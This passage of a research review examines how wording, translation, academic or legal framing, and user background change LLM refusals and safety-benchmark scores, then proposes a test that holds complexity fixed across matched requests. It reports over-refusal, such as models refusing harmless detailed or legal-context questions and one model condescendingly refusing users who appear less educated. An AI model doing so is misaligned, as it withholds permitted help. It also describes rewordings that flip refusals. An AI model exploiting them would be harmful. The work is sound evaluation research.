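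Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, asked whether detectors respond to what a message does or to the words it contains. Two of the three work for Tuteliq, the company that makes the detector in Tuzhykov's audit. They tested five open systems, including two current guard models, on hateful and harmless sentences in 11 languages. Some sentences share a slur or swear word and differ only in how they use it. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than a native speaker at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones.

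This is good evidence that detectors depend too much on wording. However, Sabadin and colleagues compared sentences that look alike but differ in meaning, and a test of complexity needs simpler and harder versions of the same text. A detector could fail their test because it gives too much weight to slurs and still do well on a complexity test, as long as the harder version kept the important words.

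The results so far can't be combined to estimate how much, if at all, recall falls on complex text. The stance-detection study measured recall by readability, but for political opinions and with models that are now old. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used current guards and safety labels, but they reworded only ordinary requests, and the wording often didn't affect the decision. A guard could lose 10 points of recall on harmful text written like a legal contract without contradicting either study.

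## Do language models refuse differently when the wording changes?

Rewording a harmful request can change whether a chatbot refuses it. Some requests that were refused in the original wording get a harmful answer in the new one, while others stop getting one, so the overall rate of harmful answers changes little. The best evidence comes from a study of five wordings, which the researchers did not choose for reading difficulty.

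### Five versions of 370 harmful requests

Most safety benchmarks include each harmful request only once, in one English wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested whether that wording shows how a chatbot would treat the same request in other words. They took 370 requests about physical harm, hacking, fraud and violent crime from HarmBench and AdvBench, and prepared four more versions of each:

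- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a very different language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back into English
- a Chinese translation
- a mixed version, in English but with the noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect version, which a language model recast as a hypothetical question

Some earlier studies asked the chatbot being tested to translate or rephrase the requests, so their results depended on its skill at rephrasing as well as its safety. Zhou and colleagues prepared every version in advance and sent the same text to all five chatbots. They used translation software for most of the rewording because it doesn't refuse harmful material.

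The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the chatbots tested, compare each new version with the original to check that they were still harmful requests. It classified 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions as keeping the harmful intent, but only 82% of the indirect versions. Some of the indirect versions had become abstract questions that a chatbot could safely answer.

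The same Claude model then judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained harmful content that someone could use. A person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing Claude's labels. Their agreement on harmful content, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 overall and above 0.8 for English, Chinese and mixed text. Agreement in each language matters because a judge that read Chinese poorly could create false differences between versions. GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed with Claude less closely (0.67), although the two found almost the same number of harmful responses.

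The last control was for chance. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so five attempts might produce more harmful answers than one even if the wording stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues set the chatbots' randomness to zero and sent the original requests five times to two of them, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 almost always phrased its answer differently, but neither chatbot gave a harmful answer to any request it had first handled safely. For these two, the differences between versions are very unlikely to be random. Zhou and colleagues did not run this check on the other three chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the largest effect.

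### Many reversals, little overall change

Comparing four new versions of the requests with the original for five chatbots gives 20 tests. Each test uses only the requests whose label changed, and measures whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Six differences were statistically significant, and in five of them the new version drew fewer harmful answers. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini with Chinese translations, the label changed to unsafe for 24 requests and to safe for 2.

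These tests could miss moderate effects. In a typical one, 26 labels changed, and the test would reliably detect only a split of about 20 to 6 or wider.

The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer. The last column shows the percentage of requests that the chatbot handled safely in the original wording but not in at least one other wording.

| Chatbot | Original wording | Each of the four new versions | At least one of the five | Newly unsafe |
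|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 to 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 10.8 to 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 6.5 to 14.3 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 6.8 to 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

The row for Gemini 2.5 Pro looks contradictory. Each new version drew fewer harmful answers than the original, yet 13.0% of the requests became unsafe in at least one of them. GPT-4o-mini's results on the indirect version show how this can happen. These counts follow from the published percentages:

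| | Unsafe in the indirect version | Safe in the indirect version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in the original | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Safe in the original | 15 | 327 | 342 |
| Total | 31 | 339 | 370 |

The number of requests labelled unsafe rose only from 28 to 31, but 27 requests changed label. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the indirect version changed about 45 requests from unsafe to safe and 17 from safe to unsafe, halving its rate of harmful answers.

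The "newly unsafe" figures also combine four new versions of each request. A request counts if it fails in any of the four, and nothing is subtracted for requests that become safe. Adding versions can therefore raise the figures but never lower them, so they don't mean that rewording made the chatbots 5% to 13% more dangerous.

A benchmark that words each request only one way misses many failures. On average, a single version exposed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five versions, and three versions exposed 85%. Most of the missed failures are not due to changes in meaning. When Zhou and colleagues excluded the versions that had lost their harmful intent, the share of requests that failed at least once fell only from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.

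Refusals and harmful answers sometimes fell together. When the requests were translated into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71% to 59%, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 15% to 8%. The share of responses that were neither rose from about 14% to 34%. Some of these may have been harmful answers that were cut off too early, because the researchers capped responses at 256 tokens (roughly 200 English words). A tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that translation made the model less safe.

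### The same instability on harmless prompts

Zhou and colleagues also reworded the 250 safe prompts in XSTest in the same ways. Depending on the model, the models answered 6% to 18% of these prompts in the original wording but refused at least one reworded version. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest rate and DeepSeek-V3 the highest. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this rate was higher than the share of harmful requests whose responses became unsafe after rewording.

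Many of the chatbots' decisions seem to be close enough that a new wording can change them in either direction. If rewording only weakened their safety training, they should have become more willing to answer everything, which they did not. The comparison is rough, because the harmless and harmful prompts covered different topics and the repeated runs included only harmful ones. XSTest prompts also contain many alarming words, and a single word can trigger a refusal, so they may be more sensitive to rewording than ordinary prompts.

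A study of text complexity would be misleading if it counted only the requests that become unsafe, because dense rewrites would probably make some requests unsafe even if density had no effect on average.

Zhou and colleagues did not grade their versions by readability. Half of the new versions contain Chinese, which makes them hard for an English speaker to read but does not mean they have long words or tangled sentences. The paraphrases stayed in English, but back-translation can make a sentence simpler or clumsier. All five chatbots had been available for at least a year when the study appeared. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

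### Sentence structure and refusal

*InfoFlood* (2025) reports that excessive linguistic complexity can weaken refusal, but it studied deliberate attacks rather than ordinary dense prose.

There is some evidence about sentence structure and the opposite error, in which models refuse a legitimate request. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests to rewrite hateful text so that it is no longer hateful, which models sometimes refuse because the text is offensive. The study compared the wrongly refused texts with the full collections in Spanish, Chinese, French, German and Korean, measuring complexity by the number of clauses and how deeply the parts of each sentence nest inside one another.

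The refused texts had much the same structure as the rest, though those refused by a few models were slightly simpler. Text length also made little difference. The study concludes that complex syntax does not meaningfully contribute to false refusals in this task, and that meaning and context matter more.

This study provides more direct evidence than Zhou and colleagues because it measures complexity. But it compares different texts rather than harder and easier versions of the same text, so differences in content could hide a small effect. Also, if a model refuses most of a collection, the refused texts will resemble the whole collection whatever caused the refusals. The two complexity measures don't cover vocabulary, and the study doesn't test whether complex harmful requests get past a model more often.

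### Academic and legal framing

Complex language often comes with a professional setting, such as a thesis or a court case. Models can react to the setting even when the question is simple.

Anthropic reported a test of this in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing how it tested the new model. The company's usual safety tests had become too easy to show differences between its models, so it generated 140,000 harder prompts in English. It made the harmful requests vaguer about their purpose and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications and academic framing. The table compares the results with those from the English part of its standard test.

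| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, standard | Harmful requests handled safely, harder | Harmless requests refused, standard | Harmless requests refused, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

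Safety on harmful requests barely changed, but the two smaller models refused far more of the harmless ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a very detailed background as an attempt to seem legitimate. In one example, a medical student asks about the symptoms of chemical exposure after more than 200 words about a hospital placement, a supervisor and some textbooks. Sonnet 4.5 declined and listed the detailed setup among its concerns, while Opus 4.6 answered.

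The standard and harder tests used different prompts, and the standard one also covered explosives, so small differences in their results mean little. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 is too large to dismiss, but text complexity probably didn't cause it. One of Anthropic's examples is a question about how unconscious bias forms. Adding a graduate thesis as context lengthens the question from 17 words to 37 but raises its Fog index only from about 16 to 17. Most of the change is in the question's length and context.

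A legal setting can have an even stronger effect on small models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added the same supreme-court prefix to harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Averaged over five topics, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 17% to 46% in French and from 16% to 52% in German. Google's Gemma 4 E4B also refused more, though from a much lower starting point, while Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the prefix. The prompts were otherwise identical, so their difficulty can't explain the increase.

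Technical subjects don't necessarily cause refusals. *HealMed* (2026) counted how often four commercial models outright refused to answer medical questions in nine languages. In English, none of the models refused any of the 400 questions. Across all nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, mostly in Swahili and Zulu, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%.

### Refusals by user background

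Models can also refuse because of who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short user biography in front of ordinary multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. The biographies differed in education, command of English and country of origin. According to MIT News' *Study*, the team presented the work at AAAI, a major AI conference, in January 2026. They first released it in 2024, so the models date from that year or earlier.

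The researchers counted a refusal when a model chose none of the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions refused. "Foreign" means a user from outside the US.

| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| US, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| US, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
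| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Only Claude 3 Opus refused one group much more often than the others: people with both a foreign background and little schooling. It refused them three times as often as it refused when given no biography. Either trait alone made little difference. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused slightly less often with any of the biographies than without one.

Some of Claude's refusals treated ordinary school science as dangerous. One exam question was about which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude correctly answered "nuclear" when the prompt included no user biography, but when the biography described a Russian villager with little schooling, it declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language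 in 44% of those to less educated users, compared with under 1% of those to highly educated users.

Because the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that a user's apparent background can change whether a model answers. It isn't evidence that harder questions get more refusals. The Russian villager's biography has shorter words and a lower Fog index than the American neuroscientist's, so a tester who sorted these prompts by readability could have found that Claude refused easier text more often and missed the real cause, the user's apparent background.

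Claude declined one question on the grounds that its terminology was "quite technical and specific" and seemed outside the user's experience in a small village. Claude may therefore have been more likely to refuse technical questions when the user seemed poorly educated. But a model's stated reason may not be the real one, and testing whether difficulty affected refusals would require questions at several levels of difficulty for each biography.

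The biographies also mix what users say about themselves with how they write. The villager uses broken English to describe a life with little schooling, so either the language or the background could have affected Claude. Broken English alone may not explain the refusals, because the more educated foreign users include an astrophysicist who also writes in broken English, and Claude refused that group only 3.77% of the time. However, the study used few biographies and acknowledges that the generated ones are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

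*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) separates identity from writing style more directly. In its tests, Google's Gemma 3 12B was more likely to refuse when the prompt explicitly stated that the user was Black. The increase almost disappeared when the prompt instead signalled the same background through African American English. Prompts in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, got even fewer refusals. In this model, nonstandard wording made refusal less likely and a stated identity made it more likely. Dialect is different from difficulty, but if a test changes both the apparent user and the wording, their effects could cancel out.

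### Wording in the newest system cards

Recent models refuse very few harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused none of the harmless prompts on sensitive topics when it ran without standing instructions, and 0.34% with the instructions Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its consumer site. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, but the card doesn't include a separate set of restyled prompts like the one used for Opus 4.6.

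The standing instructions had a larger effect on harmful requests. Fable 5.1 handled 94.7% of them safely without instructions and 99.5% with the instructions used on claude.ai. A comparison of plain and complex prompts would need to keep these instructions the same, because adding them raised the safe rate by almost 5 points with no change to the users' wording.

Topic also affects the rate. Without instructions, Fable 5.1's rate was almost 2 points lower than Claude Opus 5's, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also reports a slightly lower rate for that model than for Opus 5, mainly because of drug questions.

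Anthropic's policy experts, who read the test conversations for the Fable 5.1 card, found the model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when a user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Academic framing had the opposite effect on Sonnet 4.5, making it suspicious of harmless questions. The experts' finding is the card's best evidence on wording, but it is an impression from reading conversations, not a measured rate. It is also not direct evidence about text complexity, since an academic purpose can be stated in very simple words.

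Testers of current models must also establish whether a refusal came from the model or from the provider's classifier. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* separates refusals that a model writes from requests that the classifier stops. On a difficult set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier accounted for almost three-quarters of the refusals a user would see. If total refusals rose on complex prompts, the increase could come from the classifier alone.

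## Can difficult text distort the scoring of safety tests?

A chatbot that can't understand a harmful request may reply with nonsense. The reply is harmless, but it doesn't show that the chatbot recognised the request as harmful. If difficult wording produces more of these replies, a safety test's result will depend on how the tester scores them.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests in plain wording and gives harmful answers to the other 50. In dense wording, it refuses 30, gives harmful answers to 30 and replies to 40 with nonsense. Harmful answers and refusals have both fallen from 50% to 30%, so the chatbot looks safer with dense wording by the first measure and less safe by the second. An average that scores a refusal as 1, nonsense as 0.5 and a harmful answer as 0 is 0.5 both times, so it doesn't show the change.

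Most safety tests have no separate category for such replies. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates.

Some tests use half marks. In *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a language model acts as judge and gives 0 for detailed help with a risky request, 1 for a refusal, and 0.5 for a response that is ambiguous or avoids the request without refusing. The main result was the share of responses scoring 1, so a 0.5 counted the same as a 0. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) instead averaged the scores of two judges. A middling result can therefore mean that both judges were unsure, or that one called the response harmful and the other safe. Kaiyom and colleagues designed this scoring around 24 prominent models, none known to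 have fewer than 7 billion parameters.

### Small models and ambiguous results

In August 2026 Shaik and colleagues applied this kind of scoring to 26 small models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, released in 2019) to H2O.ai's Danube 3.1 (4 billion). They used five benchmarks. One, BBQ, tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge. The other four, AIR-Bench, HarmBench, SALAD-Bench and Simple Safety Tests, produced 715,312 judged responses in total.

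More than three-quarters of those responses came from SALAD-Bench, whose judge estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. The researchers converted these probabilities to the same three scores. An ambiguous score on SALAD-Bench therefore means that the judge gave an intermediate probability, not necessarily that the response was nonsensical.

For HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests, a GPT judge and a Llama judge both scored 16 of the models:

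| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, according to GPT | 55% | 6% |
| Ambiguous, according to Llama | 47% | 3% |
| Both judges gave the same label | 75% | 81% |
| One judge said harmful, the other safe | 4% | 11% |

Simple Safety Tests has 100 prompts, usually one or two sentences long, about obvious harms. The low ambiguity of responses to them fits the idea that harder prompts produce more ambiguous responses, but HarmBench prompts also request different things. For example, some request copyrighted text, which a small model may not have memorised, however easy the prompt is to read.

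A safety test can produce few ambiguous results and still score responses inaccurately. Shaik and colleagues conclude that the judges agree reliably when a response is clear, but among the responses that neither judge called ambiguous, the two gave opposite verdicts on 11% for HarmBench and 12% for Simple Safety Tests. In almost all of the HarmBench disagreements, GPT called the response safe and Llama called it harmful. Llama also found harm in 14% of the responses that GPT called ambiguous, so some of those may not have been harmless nonsense. Shaik and colleagues had no human labels to show which judge was right, whereas Zhou and colleagues checked their judge against a person's labels.

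### Capability mistaken for safety

GPT-2 Small can only continue a text, and nobody trained it to refuse requests. On AIR-Bench, 69% of its responses were ambiguous. Its average score of 0.59 still placed it fifth of the 26 models, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B at 0.53:

| AIR-Bench result | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7% | 43% |
| Ambiguous | 69% | 7% |
| Safe | 24% | 50% |

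GPT-2 Small gave fewer harmful answers, probably because it could rarely give a useful answer to anything. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-5 may look worse than GPT-2 on a safety test because it can help someone design a weapon.

*Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability across common chat models. A model may therefore score better partly because it is more capable, without any separate improvement in safety.

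Ambiguity is mainly a problem with small models. Shaik and colleagues found far less of it on AIR-Bench among models with at least 7 billion parameters. Within their group of 26, though, size correlated only weakly with ambiguity (−0.27, not statistically significant), while training to follow instructions correlated more strongly (−0.49). Larger models present a different problem on HarmBench. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a Stanford database with results for 81 models, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

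### Hard prompts or poor responses?

Shaik and colleagues report in their abstract that ambiguous results correlate with prompt complexity. They scored the prompts with several measures, including Flesch–Kincaid and Fog, and calculated the share of models that gave an ambiguous response to each prompt. But the six strongest correlations they show all concern the responses.

Ambiguity was more common when responses were longer, less predictable (higher perplexity) and denser in content words such as nouns and verbs. It was less common when responses used more advanced vocabulary, were more coherent and stayed closer to the prompt.

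These correlations support the narrower claim that judges tend to call rambling or off-topic responses ambiguous, which is close to the definition of the label. They neither show nor rule out that hard-to-read prompts caused the rambling. If difficult prompts sometimes make a small model ramble, ambiguity would still correlate more strongly with the rambling than with the prompt's readability, because models also ramble for other reasons. Shaik and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from those other reasons because they compared different requests.

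They also trained classifiers to predict which responses the judge would call ambiguous. On models the classifiers had not seen, balanced accuracy was 80% on AIR-Bench and 83% on HarmBench, compared with 50% for guessing, so the ambiguity is not just random noise from the judge. However, the classifiers could use measures of the response as well as the prompt, so their success doesn't show how much the prompt mattered. Classifiers trained on either of these benchmarks did little better than guessing on SALAD-Bench, at 55% to 57%.

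### How half marks change the rankings

Suppose model A gives harmful responses to 20% of requests, ambiguous ones to 60% and safe ones to 20%. Model B gives harmful responses to 50% and safe ones to 50%. Their order depends on what the tester does with the ambiguous responses:

| Treatment of ambiguous responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Half marks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Count as safe | 0.80 | 0.50 |
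| Count as harmful | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Leave out | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Which order is more useful depends on the question. If the question is which model does less harm, it is A, provided the ambiguous responses are harmless. If the question is how often each model recognises a harmful request and handles it safely, the rate is 50% for B and anywhere from 20% to 80% for A.

Real rankings changed almost as much. Shaik and colleagues re-scored the models, counting each ambiguous response as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and also leaving those responses out. On HarmBench, the average model's position varied by 7.4 places out of 16 with the GPT judge and by 4.5 with the Llama judge. On Simple Safety Tests, it varied by only about one place.

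### The adjusted score

Shaik and colleagues propose reducing the average score *S* in proportion to the share of ambiguous results, *R*:

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S \times (1 - R)$$

Model A's score falls to 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, while model B's stays at 0.50. On AIR-Bench, the adjustment moves GPT-2 Small from fifth place to 19th. This seems fairer because the model rarely gave a clear refusal.

The researchers call the adjusted score a diagnostic and don't claim that it measures safety. It would have serious faults as a safety measure. It ranks B above A, although B gives harmful responses two and a half times as often. It also gives a model whose responses are all ambiguous a 0, the same as a model whose responses are all harmful.

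A model can even raise its adjusted score by giving more harmful responses. If half of A's ambiguous responses became harmful, its harmful rate would rise from 20% to 50%, and its adjusted score would rise from 0.20 to 0.245. Replacing a few ambiguous responses with harmful ones raises the score of any model whose harmful rate is below 50%. On HarmBench, the adjustment moves Danube 3.1 up 14 places, although 47% of its responses were harmful. It moves GPT-2 Small down 11 places, although only 1% of its responses were harmful.

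Shaik and colleagues also recommend reporting the ambiguity rate itself. With all three rates, a reader can see that A is less harmful and B is clearer, which no single score can show.

### Did the model understand the request?

The best evidence that misunderstanding can look like safety comes from research on languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on harmful requests in English and on translations into Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, which have relatively little text online. For each request, the models had a tool that could fetch a web page that would help with it. When a model fetched the page, the researchers judged its answer.

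For the four smallest models, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the other four languages. Refusals stayed at about 25%, but the models became less helpful, with unusable answers rising from 8.2% to 22.0%.

Nawal and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the goal of each request in English. The small models correctly summarised 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other languages. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers was similar across languages when the models understood the request (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages). When they didn't understand it, the rate was lower in the other languages (53.7%) than in English (63.8%).

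The four commercial models understood far more of the translated requests, and their share of harmful answers rose instead, from 46.5% to 60.7%. The translations made weak models look safer and strong models look less safe. Difficult English might have a similar effect, though probably a smaller one, since even weak models were trained on far more formal English than Igbo. The refusal and failure figures come from an automated audit that no person checked.

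In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models in ten African languages. They call replies that fail to help only because they are garbled or incomplete "incidental non-assistance", and warn that counting refusals without checking language quality may overstate safety. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) labelled misunderstood requests separately. Five small models gave almost no harmful answers to the versions they had the most trouble reading, mostly because they misunderstood the requests. The study included no harmless requests for comparison, so the models may have had the same trouble with any text in that form.

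Evaluators can also count only the requests that a model understood, instead of adjusting the score. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Omni-SafetyBench* for models that accept images, video and sound as well as text. They asked each model to describe the input, then calculated the rates of harm and refusal among the inputs it had described correctly. If model A understood only the 40% of requests that it answered clearly, its harmful rate by this method would be 50%, the same as B's.

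Scoring only the requests that a model understood removes nonsense from the score, but it can also remove real harm. The small models that Nawal and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to more than half of the translated requests whose goal they couldn't summarise, perhaps because the web page supplied the content. This method also complicates comparisons of plain and dense wording. If a weak model understood 90 of 100 plain requests but only 60 of the dense versions, the two rates would cover different sets of requests unless the tester kept only those that the model understood in both versions.

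### When the judge misreads the response

The wording of a response can also mislead the judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models whether a response or an altered copy of it was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. When the only change was an apology at the start, GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology more often than the original, by a net 97 percentage points.

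Wordiness, which is more relevant to text complexity, had less effect. When the copy said the same thing at greater length, most judges either showed little preference or favoured the shorter original, by up to 25 points. In a more realistic test that compared responses from different models, wordier phrasing shifted the results by less than 2.5 points. But style can matter more when a judge labels a single response. *Know Thy Judge* reports that changes in style raised the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by as much as 24 points. If dense prompts lead chatbots to write in a different style, a test could record a change in safety that is actually due to the judge's errors.

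Some judges refuse to grade certain responses. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, it graded only 73% of one model's HarmBench responses, mainly because it refused to assess harmful text. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, describes a judge that declined to grade 34 of 800 responses, 22 of them in Somali. The researchers labelled all 34 by hand and put 17 of the Somali ones in an "unclear" category, for responses that were empty, off-topic or gibberish. Dropping the ungraded responses would have made the Somali results look clearer than they were.

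## How should a safety test stratified by text complexity be designed?

A direct test needs harmful requests in plain and complex versions that mean the same thing. Nobody has published such a test, so the design below is a proposal. Most of its parts come from disaggregated evaluation (reporting a system's accuracy separately for different groups) and the statistics of medical tests. It uses 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones, each in four versions, making 3,200 prompts.

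### Why sorting existing prompts isn't enough

The cheapest approach is to take an existing collection of harmful prompts, score them for readability and compare a guard's recall on the plain and complex ones. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a guard catches 95% of insults and 70% of requests about technical hazards at every level of complexity. In the collection, most of the insults are plain and most of the technical requests are complex:

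| | Insults | Technical hazards | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain band | 900 | 100 | 855 + 70 | 92.5% |
| Complex band | 200 | 800 | 190 + 560 | 75.0% |

Recall seems to fall by 17.5 points, although complexity has no effect on this guard. The whole gap comes from topic.

The same problem can hide a real effect. Suppose recall is 10 points lower on complex text than on plain text for both topics, falling from 95% to 85% for insults and from 70% to 60% for technical requests. If the plain band has 200 insults and 800 technical requests, and the complex band has 900 insults and 100 technical requests, overall recall is 75% on plain text and 82.5% on complex text.

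*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model can be less accurate for one group than another because a confounder is more common in that group. One remedy the paper studies is weighting the data. In the first example, giving both topics equal weight makes recall 82.5% in each band. But a tester can only weight for measured factors, and weighting makes the recall estimate less precise. The plain band has only 100 technical requests, so the standard error of its weighted recall is 2.3 percentage points, about twice what it would be with 500 requests on each topic.

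*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exploratory evaluations, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory ones, which test a clear hypothesis and must account for everything else that affects accuracy. It classes most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. Sorting existing prompts by readability is also exploratory. It is a sensible first step, but confirming that complexity itself affects accuracy requires matched versions of the same requests, written at different levels of complexity.

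Barocas and colleagues warn that holding other factors constant can hide problems. If a test of face recognition includes only people without glasses, it can't reveal that glasses cause more errors for women than for men. A test of short prompts could miss an effect that appears only in long ones. The proposal therefore covers five topics and two lengths (about 30 and 150 words), and keeps topic and length the same across the versions of each request.

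### Writing the versions

The four versions combine plain or difficult words with short or tangled sentences. This is how they would look for one of the harmless requests:

| Version | Text | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | My gran gets calls from people who say they work for her bank. They ask for her card number. How can she tell if a call is fake? | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Difficult words | My grandmother receives telephone calls from individuals purporting to represent her bank. They request the number of her card. How might she differentiate fraudulent calls from legitimate ones? | 10.0 | 15.2 |
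| Tangled sentence | How can my gran, whom people who say they work for the bank she uses call to ask for her card number, tell if a call is fake? | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Both | How might my grandmother, whom individuals purporting to represent the bank that she uses telephone to request the number of her card, differentiate fraudulent calls from legitimate ones? | 17.2 | 22.6 |

All four versions have 28 words. A tester who used only the plain version and the one that combines both changes could detect a drop in recall but couldn't tell whether vocabulary or sentence structure caused it. Barocas and colleagues describe the same difficulty with photographs. If everyone who wears glasses is also badly lit, nobody can tell whether the glasses or the lighting causes the errors.

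Each harmless request has a harmful partner on the same topic, in the same four versions and at the same length. For the request about the grandmother, the partner would be about the same kind of phone call, but from the caller's side. Earlier studies did not match prompts this way. Maddula used no harmless prompts, and Zhou and colleagues used harmless prompts on different topics from the harmful ones.

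Writers must also keep the request equally direct in every version. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that guards' verdicts depend on how openly a request states its aim, even when the intent is the same.

A language model could draft the versions, but people would have to check them. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a model that rewrites texts for language learners at a chosen level. Only 45 of 60 rewritten texts matched the intended level. Texts rewritten for lower levels were shorter and strayed further from the original meaning, especially when they were scientific. Unchecked rewriting would therefore change the length and meaning of the test texts, and would probably distort those on technical topics the most.

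### Checking meaning and severity

At least three people should read each version, write down what it asks for and rate how much harm a full answer could do. Nobody should see two versions of the same request, because reading the plain version would help them understand the complex one. A separate checker then compares the summaries and the ratings.

In the example, "purporting to represent her bank" leaves open whether the callers are lying, as the plain version does. "Impersonating" is an equally difficult word, but it would have meant that they are lying. In a harmful request, a change in meaning like this could alter how severe the request is.

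If one version fails the check, the tester should drop the other versions and the partner request too, or the bands will no longer contain the same requests. Each harmful request and its partner need six rewrites in total. If each rewrite has a 92% chance of passing, about the rate that Zhou and colleagues found for their paraphrases, only 61% of the pairs will remain, so the tester would have to draft about 660 pairs to keep 400. Zhou and colleagues used the same model to check the rewrites and to judge the responses. They acknowledge that this could be circular, a problem that human checkers avoid.

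Labels need the same care, because people are likely to disagree more about hard text. Suppose a guard has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate at every level of complexity, but a tenth of the items labelled harmful in the complex band are actually harmless. Measured recall in that band would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 5%, or 81.5%. The 8.5-point drop would come entirely from labelling errors.

To avoid this, labellers should read only the plain version of a request when deciding whether it is harmful. The other versions should get the same label if they pass the meaning check. The tester should also report how often raters disagreed on each version, and repeat the analysis using only the requests on which all raters agreed. Barocas and colleagues warn that when labels are wrong and nobody can establish how, the results are meaningless however careful the design. The meaning check removes text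 that the raters couldn't follow, so the results apply only to complex text that people can still understand.

### Does the test measure complexity?

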